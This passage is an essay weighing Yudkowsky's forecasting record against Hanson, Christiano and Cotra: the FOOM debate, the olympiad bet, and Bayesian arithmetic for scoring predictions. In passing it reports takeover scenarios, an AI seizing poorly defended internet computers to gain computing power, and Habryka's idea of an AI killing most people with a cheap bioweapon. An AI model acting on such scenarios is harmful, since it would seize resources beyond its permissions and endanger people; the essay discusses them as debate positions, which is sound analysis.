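Yudkowsky's main argument was about feedback. If you own a bond with a rate of return *m* and spend the interest, the total interest you receive over *t* years grows linearly, *y* = *m* × *t*. If you reinvest it, the growth rate depends on how much you already have, *dy/dt* = *m* × *y*, and the total grows exponentially, *y* = *e*^(*m* × *t*). He thought that humans had so far used more or less fixed brains to improve their tools and knowledge, whereas an AI that rewrites its own thinking would be reinvesting.

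Yudkowsky didn't think this guaranteed fast progress, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.9994 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about two after 10,000 rounds, but if each produces 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000. He expected self-improvement to either fizzle out or explode similarly, and thought steady growth would require an unlikely coincidence. He admitted that nobody could use such equations to predict a real AI's path.

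Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. An AI that doubled its ability in an hour would be growing far faster than anything in the past, and nobody would have time to react. Hanson too expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but through a whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers that improve together.

Hanson's best example on the size of the winning team was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart was decades ahead of almost everyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools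 did too little to improve the minds doing the inventing.

Yudkowsky also thought that algorithms mattered much more than hardware. He guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, though he called this a rough estimate without real numbers. He thought hardware could still play an important role if a slowly improving AI took over poorly defended computers on the internet, because the extra computing power might tip it into an intelligence explosion. Hanson said less about hardware, but in 2011 he wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast amounts of knowledge and computing power.

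They also disagreed about whether AI would be one general system or many specialised ones. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a large population of AIs that were each good at a few things and traded skills with one another, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. Yudkowsky compared this to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He thought any AI with human-like skill at biology research, for example, could also learn many other jobs.

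Hanson thought that "uploads", detailed scans of human brains running on computers, were slightly more likely to come first than AI that people had designed. Yudkowsky expected designed AI first.

Hanson wrote a post praising Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had decided that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was right. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He suggested testing this by replacing all its English words with random symbols, and expected that Cyc could then do very little. Hanson answered that the same swap would leave a person unable to hold a conversation.

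### 1a3orn's question-by-question scoring

In June 2023, the LessWrong user 1a3orn scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the book of the debate, gave page numbers, and mostly kept to claims that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. 1a3orn judged whose view would have left a believer more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate.

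Five questions seemed relatively easy to judge, and Yudkowsky won two of them. He was clearly right about Cyc, since modern language models work without it. Hanson had conceded by 2011 that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky also looked right that designed AI would come before uploads, but this counted for less because Hanson had only slightly favored uploads and both men were very unsure about dates.

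Hanson won the other three. Yudkowsky had expected that it would be very hard to transfer what one AI had learned to another, because even two copies of the same program would develop private concepts. Hanson had expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, which would make sharing easier. By 2023 most leading systems used the same basic design, the transformer, and researchers routinely reused parts of one trained network in another. For much the same reason, Hanson was right that improvements to one AI project would help others.

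The third win was on computing power, which 1a3orn thought was perhaps the central trend of the period. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, mattered mainly because its designers ran an old kind of method on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. The computing power used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Someone who believed Yudkowsky would have found this extremely surprising.

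Two further questions were harder to judge. Hanson thought AIs would need the knowledge that humans have accumulated over centuries, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without much of it. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as support, since in 2017 it became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. 1a3orn granted that this was some evidence but gave more weight to language models, which developers train on a large fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn also cited systems that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, but the Dota example was wrong, because OpenAI's system learned from scratch by playing against itself.

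The last question was whether simple designs would generalize well. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and said that GPT-3 had confirmed his side of the argument even more strongly than he expected. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the claim. Yudkowsky did predict that human-level AI would be able to do many different things, but that isn't the same as predicting that its design would be simple. He had also said that existing AI was about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, away from something superhuman. 1a3orn thought Hanson was ahead on whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones.

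Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear Hanson win. Several commenters objected to the verdict on sharing. One pointed out that merging two language models usually works only if they started from the same partly trained network. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky would have guessed. Others replied with examples of transfer between networks, including hobbyists who trained small models on text written by GPT-4.

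### Christiano's split verdict and Habryka's defence

A year earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano had said he thought Yudkowsky's general expectations for AI progress had clearly held up better than Hanson's. Hanson had based his estimate of about 300 years partly on asking researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, said 5% for reasoning by analogy, which at a constant pace would leave another 380 years. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in Mitchell's research, and it got nine right.

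Christiano also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI would need separate engineering for each subject. But he marked Yudkowsky down heavily for the idea that a small group could suddenly build an AI and take over the world. Christiano thought the realistic question was now whether a $10 trillion company could rapidly grow into a $300 trillion one, which he called a different game. He also thought AI was taking much longer to go from mediocre to excellent human performance than Yudkowsky had led people to expect.

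Despite this, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky's view seemed better than Hanson's on their overall disagreements in 2008. Kokotajlo agreed that the result depended on how much weight each topic got. Garfinkel, who had put the debate on his list of Yudkowsky's mistakes, also thought Hanson had done badly on Cyc and on specialised modules.

Habryka defended the small-team claim by arguing that a few people do most of the important work. He guessed that nine well-chosen OpenAI employees could have made 80% as much progress as the whole company did at the time of GPT-2. He added that small software teams quite often beat teams of a thousand, and that OpenAI itself had started small when its rivals already had hundreds of staff. Habryka admitted that Davis's later count of about 290 GPT-4 contributors was a setback for this view.

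Habryka also objected to the picture of a company growing to $300 trillion, saying that an AI might instead kill 99% of people with a cheap bioweapon and rebuild the economy afterwards. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had described a different scenario in 2008, in which an AI is so much better at research that it quickly outproduces the rest of the world.

The two men were partly arguing about different claims. Habryka's examples support the claim that a small team can stay near the frontier. That is much easier to defend than the claim Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating, that a small team can get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. So far nobody has come close to doing that.

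### Self-improving AI and the basement since 2023

In December 2008, Yudkowsky made one part of his view unusually easy to check by listing outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one of them, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart person, then somewhat further, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding itself well enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He expected the real explosion to begin when an AI became smart enough to do AI theory.

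By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. It had been helping with research for some time, but no AI had jumped from modest ability to far beyond everything else within weeks, as Yudkowsky described. This is some evidence against his view, though people still direct much of the work, and he can say that current systems don't yet understand AI theory well enough to redesign themselves. If AI systems do nearly all the research for years and progress stays smooth, something he ruled out will have happened. Hanson will have been wrong about speed if AI systems suddenly race ahead, even if it happens at a huge company and not in a basement.

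Companies have continued to sell these tools to everyone, which also looks more like Hanson's story. Christiano said in 2022 that a team becoming three times as productive with an AI coding tool was what Hanson had in mind, especially since companies were selling such tools instead of keeping them for their own use.

Training costs have moved further beyond what a basement project could afford. In 2022 Habryka himself expected that within a few years the best systems would cost at least about $100 million to train. The leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computing power, so a small independent team would need a much cheaper method to compete.

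Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that someone may find such a method. He doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence and expects a different approach to replace them. He thinks that once researchers discover it, they may need surprisingly little computing power or further work to get from unimpressive results to superintelligence. If he is right, the vast cost of language models is weak evidence about the AI that will matter most.

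This defence is coherent, and the human brain does run on very little power. But it means that language models cannot count against the small-team claim unless they reach superintelligence themselves. It also conflicts with another defence of Yudkowsky, who cited GPT-3 as an example of general AI turning out as he expected. If language models are evidence for him on generality, they must also be evidence against him on computing power and team size.

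| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By late 2026 | Who gains | Who disputes this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the jump | Weeks or hours | Much slower, across the economy | AI helps with AI research, but no sudden jump | Hanson so far, still open | Yudkowsky's defenders, who expect the jump later |
| Winning team | Small, with deep insights | Many contributors | Large companies lead | Hanson so far | Habryka in part, and Byrnes |
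| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Central | Huge growth in spending | Hanson | Byrnes, for future methods |
| Human knowledge and data | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Leading models learn from human writing, then practise on problems | Hanson, slightly | Yudkowsky, citing AlphaGo Zero |
| General or specialised AI | One system learns many jobs | Many specialised systems | The same models write, code and do mathematics | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn doubts he predicted a simple design |
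| Sharing between AIs | Difficult | Easy once designs converge | Similar designs, with some reuse of trained models | Hanson, according to 1a3orn | Several commenters |
| Uploads or designed AI first | Designed AI | Uploads, slightly | Designed AI far ahead | Yudkowsky, slightly | Hardly anyone |
| Cyc | Hopeless | Promising | Leading models don't need it | Yudkowsky | Hardly anyone |

### How the choice of claims picks the winner

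If each of 1a3orn's five easier questions is worth one point, Hanson wins 3–2. But two of his points come from the same prediction, that AI designs would converge. If they count as one, the score is 2–2. If they stay separate but the commenters are right about sharing what AIs have learned, Yudkowsky wins 3–2.

Adding two topics that impressed Christiano, the general pace of AI progress and the breadth of a single system, to the original 3–2 score gives Yudkowsky a 4–3 win. If computing power then counts double because it mattered so much, the score is 4–4. None of these results requires a different view of what happened in the world, and all of the choices are fairly reasonable.

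How a claim is paraphrased matters just as much. The success of language models makes Hanson look good if he claimed that AIs would need a great deal of human knowledge, but bad if he claimed that people would have to enter that knowledge by hand, which was the point of Cyc. According to Davis, Hanson also predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use random human writing, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Language models have clearly falsified the first prediction and made the second look poor.

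Even people who try to be careful can change a claim when they retell it. In 2025, Byrnes wrote that Christiano had cited the small-group view as one of Yudkowsky's failed predictions. A commenter checked Christiano's sentence and found that he had applied the word "incorrectly" only to another prediction, about physics. Byrnes apologised and changed his wording to say that Christiano had used the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. A reader who relied on the first version would have counted an open question as a failed prediction.

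So although Yudkowsky claims that he came off better than Hanson, the debate doesn't support that claim strongly enough for him to use it against other people's arguments. It doesn't show that he understood AI badly either. His only opponent was one economist who admired Cyc, so winning or losing should only modestly affect how we judge him.

### The Higgs boson and many-worlds

The prediction about physics was Yudkowsky's bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle they proposed in the 1960s and found in 2012. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano cited the bet as one of the predictions most relevant to Yudkowsky's views on how scientific fields work.

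The Higgs bet isn't evidence about how quickly AI will improve. But Yudkowsky's pessimism depends partly on his belief that AI researchers are doing their work badly, so his record of disagreeing with scientific fields is relevant. One bet is very little evidence, and a field with decades of experiments behind it is different from a young one that can't yet test its most important claims. The bet deserves some weight on the narrow question of when to overrule experts, and practically none on the chance of doom.

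A record of bets should also include the odds, because a count of wins and losses alone would make a sensible gambler look foolish. A commenter under Jotto999's post found a registry that listed two lost bets for Yudkowsky and no wins. Another commenter added that one bet was at even odds, while in the other Yudkowsky had staked 1 against Gwern's 20. Anyone who thinks they have more than a 1 in 21 chance of winning should accept odds of 20 to 1, even though they will often lose. Anyone who uses the Higgs bet against Yudkowsky should also consider in his favor that, according to another commenter, he bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year.

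Yudkowsky's claim about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the interpretation is correct. It holds that a measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each in its own branch of reality. Most of its rivals predict the same results for any experiment physicists can currently do. In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that many-worlds had plainly won and that physicists should have accepted it decades earlier.

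His critics treat this as a sign of overconfidence, and his defenders can answer that he may well be right. Both could be correct, because a person can be right and still be more confident than their evidence justifies. If a friend is 99% sure that a hidden coin shows heads because she feels lucky, she is overconfident even if it does show heads.

Everyone knows how confident to be about a coin flip, but a critic has to understand the physics to show that Yudkowsky's arguments for many-worlds don't justify near-certainty. A critic could instead look at many such claims together. If someone says 99% about each of twenty disputed questions and is right about fifteen, they were overconfident even about the fifteen they got right. But many of Yudkowsky's boldest claims in physics and philosophy may never be settled, so nobody can do this count properly. A novice who can't judge the arguments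 should leave many-worlds out of the score, while a physicist who has studied them can reasonably use it as evidence of how Yudkowsky handles expert disagreement.

### Claims a person has disowned

Christiano set aside what he called Yudkowsky's "insane pre-2002 predictions" when he assessed the debate, while Garfinkel put them at the top of his list. Yudkowsky has disowned them, but it isn't always obvious how much of an old view someone has given up. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky quoted his own 1996 essay, which asked what would happen to the rate of progress once computers were doing the research. He attributed the question to "a different Eliezer Yudkowsky" and called it horrifyingly naive, but he kept the main idea and used the question to illustrate the feedback loop at the centre of his argument.

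Someone who drops a failing forecast years before its deadline deserves more credit than someone who drops it the day after, because they learned something before the outcome was settled. A fair score can reflect this by weighting each forecast by how long the person held it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance for two years and then 20% for the remaining eight, and the event never happens. The squared error is 0.81 for the first two years and 0.04 afterwards, so the average over the ten years is about 0.19. It would have been 0.81 if the forecaster had never changed their mind, and 0.04 if they had started at 20%.

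This seems fairer than ignoring the old claims or treating them as current. Applying it to Yudkowsky would require knowing when he changed his mind, and he hasn't always given dates. Hanson should likewise get a little credit for having partly retreated on Cyc by 2011, but his original post should still count.

### Medians without their ranges

Yudkowsky has also objected to other people's forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. She estimated how much computing power training it would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then asked when someone could afford that much. The method became known as "biological anchors", and people usually remember its median date of about 2050.

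In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) used the report as his main example of bad thinking about timelines. He argued that OpenPhil and its allies had promoted badly derived beliefs at the expense of saner ones. He described the report only by its median, which was 30 years in the future.

But Cotra had given a very wide range. Her model put the chance that transformative AI would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 17% by 2036 and 78% by 2100. Yudkowsky himself had mentioned the wide intervals in a 2021 essay attacking her method.

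One commenter took Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" to mean a median of perhaps 2040, and Cotra's model gave about a 25% chance of transformative AI by then. On that reading, his probability that it arrives by 2040 was twice hers, and her probability that it doesn't was one and a half times his. Either outcome would be fairly weak evidence for one forecast over the other, and would hardly show that the less accurate one was absurd.

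Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that could raise the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. This is a much higher bar than doing most office work or passing some test of general intelligence. Comparing her date for transformative AI with someone else's date for one of these lower bars will make her forecast of AI progress look slower than it was.

Yudkowsky's dates are also hard to score. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed to his bet with Caplan about the world ending by 2030 and to his December 2022 tweet saying that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter read the tweet as a median of late 2028 for human extinction, and guessed that Cotra's median for an AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy would have been about 2056.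 On those numbers, her date will be closer if such an AI arrives after 2042. But neither the tweet nor the bet states a median. Anyone who thinks it unfair to reduce Cotra's forecast to 2050 should also object to giving Yudkowsky a precise date that he never stated.

Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong details. He said his long response to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that her timelines were too long if he had to name a direction. That direction now looks right, and Cotra later moved her median to the early 2030s, though for a somewhat less demanding milestone. But someone who says only that a forecast of 2050 is "too long" gets the same credit whether he was thinking of 2025 or 2045, and he can't lose much if the truth turns out to be 2048.

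In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thought Cotra's report had been right about the importance of scaling and about the coming boom, and that most of its assumptions had held up better than her critics' alternatives. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. A commenter in the 2025 argument noted that she had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, when many other forecasters expected far less spending. Like the 2008 debate, her report looks better when judged as a dozen separate claims than when judged by a single date.

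People also disagreed about whose forecast it was. Yudkowsky thought the report reflected worse on Open Philanthropy, which had paid for it and cited it, than on Cotra. Another commenter answered that many of the funder's staff had expected AI sooner than the report's median, and that most of its safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines. Because an organization's grants can reflect a different view from its published reports, a scorer who wants to judge Open Philanthropy should look at both, and shouldn't blame Cotra for other people's decisions.

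### Rules to agree on before scoring

Halfway through their debate, Yudkowsky reposted a list of forecasts for 2009 by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, many of which looked wrong. Hanson commented that scoring them properly would require a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts of the same things for comparison. Neither man did this for his own predictions. People can't add the missing probabilities now, but they can still agree on how to choose and judge the claims before they look at the results.

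The first step is to decide where the claims come from. 1a3orn chose well in using a single book, because that left much less room to hunt for embarrassing quotations. If a critic adds the nanotechnology essay, a defender should be able to add Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI, and both should then search everything from the same years. The same rule should apply to Hanson's 300-year estimate.

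Each claim needs the person's own words, a date, and any range or hedge that came with it. The person who made the claim, or someone sympathetic to them, should approve the paraphrase before anyone discusses the outcome. Yudkowsky would then have to produce the passage about simple designs or give up the point, and his critics would have to stop treating "I expect AI to be mostly about algorithms" as a claim that hardware is useless.

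Both sides have to say what would settle each claim and which claims are still open. Defenders of the small-team view can call it unresolved, as long as they don't also count it as a success. Claims that depend on the same prediction should share one weight, and the two sides should agree on all the weights before they fill in the results. Physics bets can go in a separate list about overruling experts. Claims that a person later disowned can count for the years when they held them.

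These rules are looser than Jotto999's four requirements because they allow claims without probabilities. Both sides would still have to include claims they would rather leave out. Yudkowsky's admirers would have to include his bad guess about desktop computers, and his critics would have to include that in 2008 he dismissed Cyc and expected a single AI to learn many different jobs. If the two sides can't agree on a list, they can score the claims twice, once using each side's choices, and publish both results.

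## How much a few resolved predictions can show

Even if Yudkowsky's admirers and critics agreed on a list of claims, the list would be short, so chance would have a large effect on the results. The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good example of how large, because both men gave a probability beforehand, the outcome is fairly clear, and Christiano wrote down in advance how much credit the winner should get.

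### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics contest for high school students. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more.

Christiano first said 4%. He then looked through ten years of old problems and found that four correct solutions had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He guessed that a very impressive theorem prover might have had a chance in six of those years, and raised his figure to 8%. He kept the 4% for the harder feat of solving the year's hardest problem.

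Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) sets out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. The stake was credit as a forecaster. Yudkowsky had given only a lower bound on his probability, so Christiano emailed him and then treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

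The terms still left some room for argument, because Yudkowsky had originally talked about an AI having the capability by the end of 2025, several months after that year's contest. Christiano said in a market on the bet at the betting site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would have given 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He also ruled out partial credit, and said a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

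In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both models scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medalists to grade its proofs.

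Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and the market resolved to yes. Before the contest, he had written that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Yudkowsky had never claimed the bet would prove much. In 2021 he compared it to learning to crawl and hoped a small portfolio of similar forecasts might follow.

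Mowshowitz thought the result wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem 6. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, although Christiano invited him to, so Christiano's 4% can't be compared with a forecast from Yudkowsky. Both men had thought an AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026) sees a solid argument that it has now solved the olympiad altogether.

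### A Bayes factor of 2

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable an outcome was on one view than on another. Gold had a probability of 16% on Yudkowsky's view and 8% on Christiano's, so the result favors Yudkowsky's number by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

A reader applies this by multiplying their earlier odds in favor of Yudkowsky's number by 2. Someone who thought the two numbers equally likely to be right should now favor Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Someone who had favored Christiano's by 10 to 1 should still favor it by 5 to 1.

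If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano's number by only

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected that no AI would win gold, so that outcome would have been only weak evidence about which of them forecasts better. Christiano calculated that Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, a doubling of the odds, if an AI won gold, and that he himself would get an eighth of a bit if none did.

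Christiano originally wrote that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. People wanted to know whose understanding of AI was better, but the bet compared only a few hours of thought by each man.

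A rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose that whoever understands AI better overall gives the better probability on a question like this 55% of the time. If Yudkowsky understands it better, the chance of gold was 0.55 × 16% + 0.45 × 8%, or 12.4%. If Christiano does, the chance was 0.45 × 16% + 0.55 × 8%, or 11.6%. The gold result therefore multiplies the odds that Yudkowsky understands AI better by 12.4/11.6, or about 1.07.

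The result also doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from everyone else. One commenter gave gold a 30% chance, which beat Yudkowsky's forecast by almost as much as his beat Christiano's. Another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

### Evidence about AI and evidence about people

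Christiano wrote that an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Such a medal shows that AI is good at mathematics, and anyone can learn that from it without deciding which researchers to trust.

Christiano thought the bet had little to do with his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving by 2022, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a sudden advance there would be little evidence about whether large, competitive industries would advance suddenly.

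The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Commenters under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* pointed out that problem 3 was unusually easy. One calculated from a chart of difficulty ratings that a problem 3 this easy had about an 8% chance of appearing. With a typical problem 3, both models might have solved four problems and missed gold, and Yudkowsky would then have lost the bet even though AI was just as good at mathematics.

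### How many questions it takes

One question like this can't settle much, but a large number could. Suppose there were 87 unrelated questions on which one forecaster always said 16% and the other always said 8%, and that 16% was the true rate. About 14 of the events would happen and 73 wouldn't. Each event that happened would double the odds in favor of the first forecaster, multiplying them by 16,384 in total. Each event that didn't happen would divide the odds by about 1.095, or by about 766 in total. The final odds would favor the first forecaster by 16,384/766, or about 21 to 1.

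Odds of 20 to 1 would make a reader who started out undecided about 95% sure which forecaster had the right numbers. To find how many questions this takes in other cases, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply factors. The natural logarithm of a Bayes factor measures the evidence in units called nats. The average evidence per question is the logarithm for each outcome, weighted by how often that outcome happens:

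0.16 × ln(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.92) = 0.1109 − 0.0764 ≈ 0.034 nats

The first term is the evidence from events that happen. The second is negative because each event that doesn't happen slightly favors the other forecaster. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0 nats. Dividing this by the unrounded average evidence per question gives 87 questions.

When forecasters disagree more sharply, they need far fewer. If one says 90%, the other says 50%, and 90% is the true rate, the average is

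0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

and about 8 questions are enough.

| Forecaster with the true rate | Other forecaster | Average evidence per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 0.034 nats | 87 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 nats | 8 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.55 nats | 5 or 6 |
| 99% | 5% | 2.9 nats | 1 |

The last row is close to the gap between Yudkowsky's and Garfinkel's estimates of the risk of AI doom. Scoring their forecasts on that one question would be enough to choose between them, but nobody can do so in time to use the answer.

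The third row describes the sort of question Christiano and Yudkowsky would have needed. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it would be very hard to find anything that he thought was 75% likely to happen within five years and Christiano thought was 25% likely. In another discussion with them that year, Cotra suggested a larger test, in which they would bet on how many of a basket of AI performance measures would rise faster than their past trends. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms, since he and Christiano would both bet on current trends continuing.

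These totals are only averages. Even if one forecaster gives 16% and the other 8% on each of 87 questions, the one with the wrong numbers has about a one in six chance of coming out ahead, and luck matters far more with six questions.

### Claims that succeed or fail together

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Two companies won gold in July 2025, but both solved the same five problems in an easy year, so the second medal adds little evidence beyond the first.

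Correlation measures how strongly outcomes go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. When *n* claims all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they tell us about as much about a person's success rate as this many independent claims:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Good and bad luck tend to cancel out as a list of independent claims gets longer. If the claims are correlated, they share some of their luck, and adding more claims doesn't cancel the shared part. For six claims with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent claims. A thousand such claims would still be equivalent to slightly less than 2.

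Even weak correlations between questions greatly reduce how much a long list can show. If each pair of the 87 questions had a correlation of 0.05, the full list would provide only about as much evidence as 16 independent questions. Most measures of AI progress depend on the same chips, investment and research ideas, so 0.05 is probably too low for a set of questions like Cotra's.

Garfinkel's six examples are correlated, though nobody can calculate how strongly. Yudkowsky made the nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build transhuman AI when he was young and expected technology to transform the world very soon. His expectation that a small team could build AGI and his low estimate of the computing power it would need both follow from the belief that intelligence depends on a few deep insights. If that belief is wrong, he made one important mistake, and counting it twice exaggerates how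 often he goes wrong. The same applies to his successes. Someone who correctly expected deep learning to keep improving shouldn't get separate credit for predicting better chatbots, better translation and better image recognition.

### Six misses out of how many?

Suppose a good forecaster and a mediocre one have each made 200 public claims, and the good one was right on 90% of them and the mediocre one on 70%. The good one has 20 misses and the mediocre one has 60, so a critic looking for six misses will almost certainly find them in either record. The Bayes factor from finding them is therefore about 1, and the six misses barely help to tell the forecasters apart.

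The six misses would be much stronger evidence if the critic had drawn six claims at random and found all of them wrong. That result is about 1,300 times as likely with the mediocre forecaster's record as with the good one's. Because the same six misses could come from a random draw or a deliberate search, a reader needs to know how the critic chose them and how many other claims the critic looked at. Admirers who list six impressive successes should answer the same questions, since even the mediocre forecaster has 140 successes to choose from.

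A bet can also mislead when one side chooses the question. Christiano thought his first estimate for the olympiad had suffered from "adverse selection", because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Anyone who gives rough numbers on a hundred subjects will be badly wrong about a few, and an opponent who can choose among them will tend to pick those. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for noticing a number that was too low, but winning on a question he chose doesn't show that Christiano's other numbers were equally bad.

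Six misses can still be strong evidence if they were the person's central commitments. People may have hundreds of opinions, but they can build their careers on only a few, so a critic has far fewer to choose from. Suppose six of someone's ten central beliefs about technology were wrong. If the ten were independent, that result is about 1,500 times as likely for a person who is right half the time as for one who is right 90% of the time.

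Here too, shared causes can reverse the result. If all six misses came from one mistaken assumption and the four successes were unrelated, the record is closer to one miss and four successes. Someone who is right 90% of the time is about twice as likely to produce that record as someone who is right half the time.

At least two of Garfinkel's examples, the nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build transhuman AI, count as central because Yudkowsky spent years acting on them. In the same comparison, a central miss is five times as likely for the person who is right half the time as for the person who is right 90% of the time. Two misses therefore multiply the odds that Yudkowsky is the less reliable kind by 25 if they are independent, and by about 5 if they amount to the same mistake. Each central belief that turned out right, such as his early view that alignment deserved serious work,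 divides those odds by 1.8. The two failures are worth taking seriously, but the result depends heavily on which other beliefs a reader counts as central. A critic should decide that from how the person spent their time and money, before checking which beliefs failed.

### What makes a prediction informative

The olympiad bet had an unusual strength in that Christiano said beforehand what each result would mean. People in this dispute have usually interpreted results only after they came out. In November 2021, for example, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, an AI that learned to play Atari games. Yudkowsky thought that the reports, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. He didn't cite only evidence that favored his own side, since two weeks earlier he had mentioned another result as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano. But neither man had said in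 advance how likely a system like EfficientZero was, so nobody can calculate a Bayes factor for it.

Sharp disagreements about the most important questions may take decades to resolve. Christiano also offered to bet on economic growth, giving more than a 25% chance that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four straight years before 2045. Economic growth has much more to do with how AI will take off than a mathematics contest does. But as Christiano acknowledged, Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

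For quicker results, two forecasters could let a third person choose thirty questions from largely unrelated fields. Both would give probabilities, then they could drop the questions on which they nearly agreed. Dropping questions is harmless if they do it before any outcome is known, because neither can tell which ones they will lose. They would then have to publish every result. If only six independent questions were left, with one forecaster at 75% and the other at 25% on each, a reader would on average learn more from the results than from 87 questions like the olympiad one.

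## How the alternatives have done: superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and sceptics

Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's mistakes, but a newcomer who gives Yudkowsky less weight has to give someone else more, even if only themselves. This improves the newcomer's beliefs only if those given more weight have made better predictions. In 2022 hardly anyone could check whether they had. Since then, several groups have made numerical forecasts of what AI would do by particular dates, and AI has already reached many of the forecast levels.

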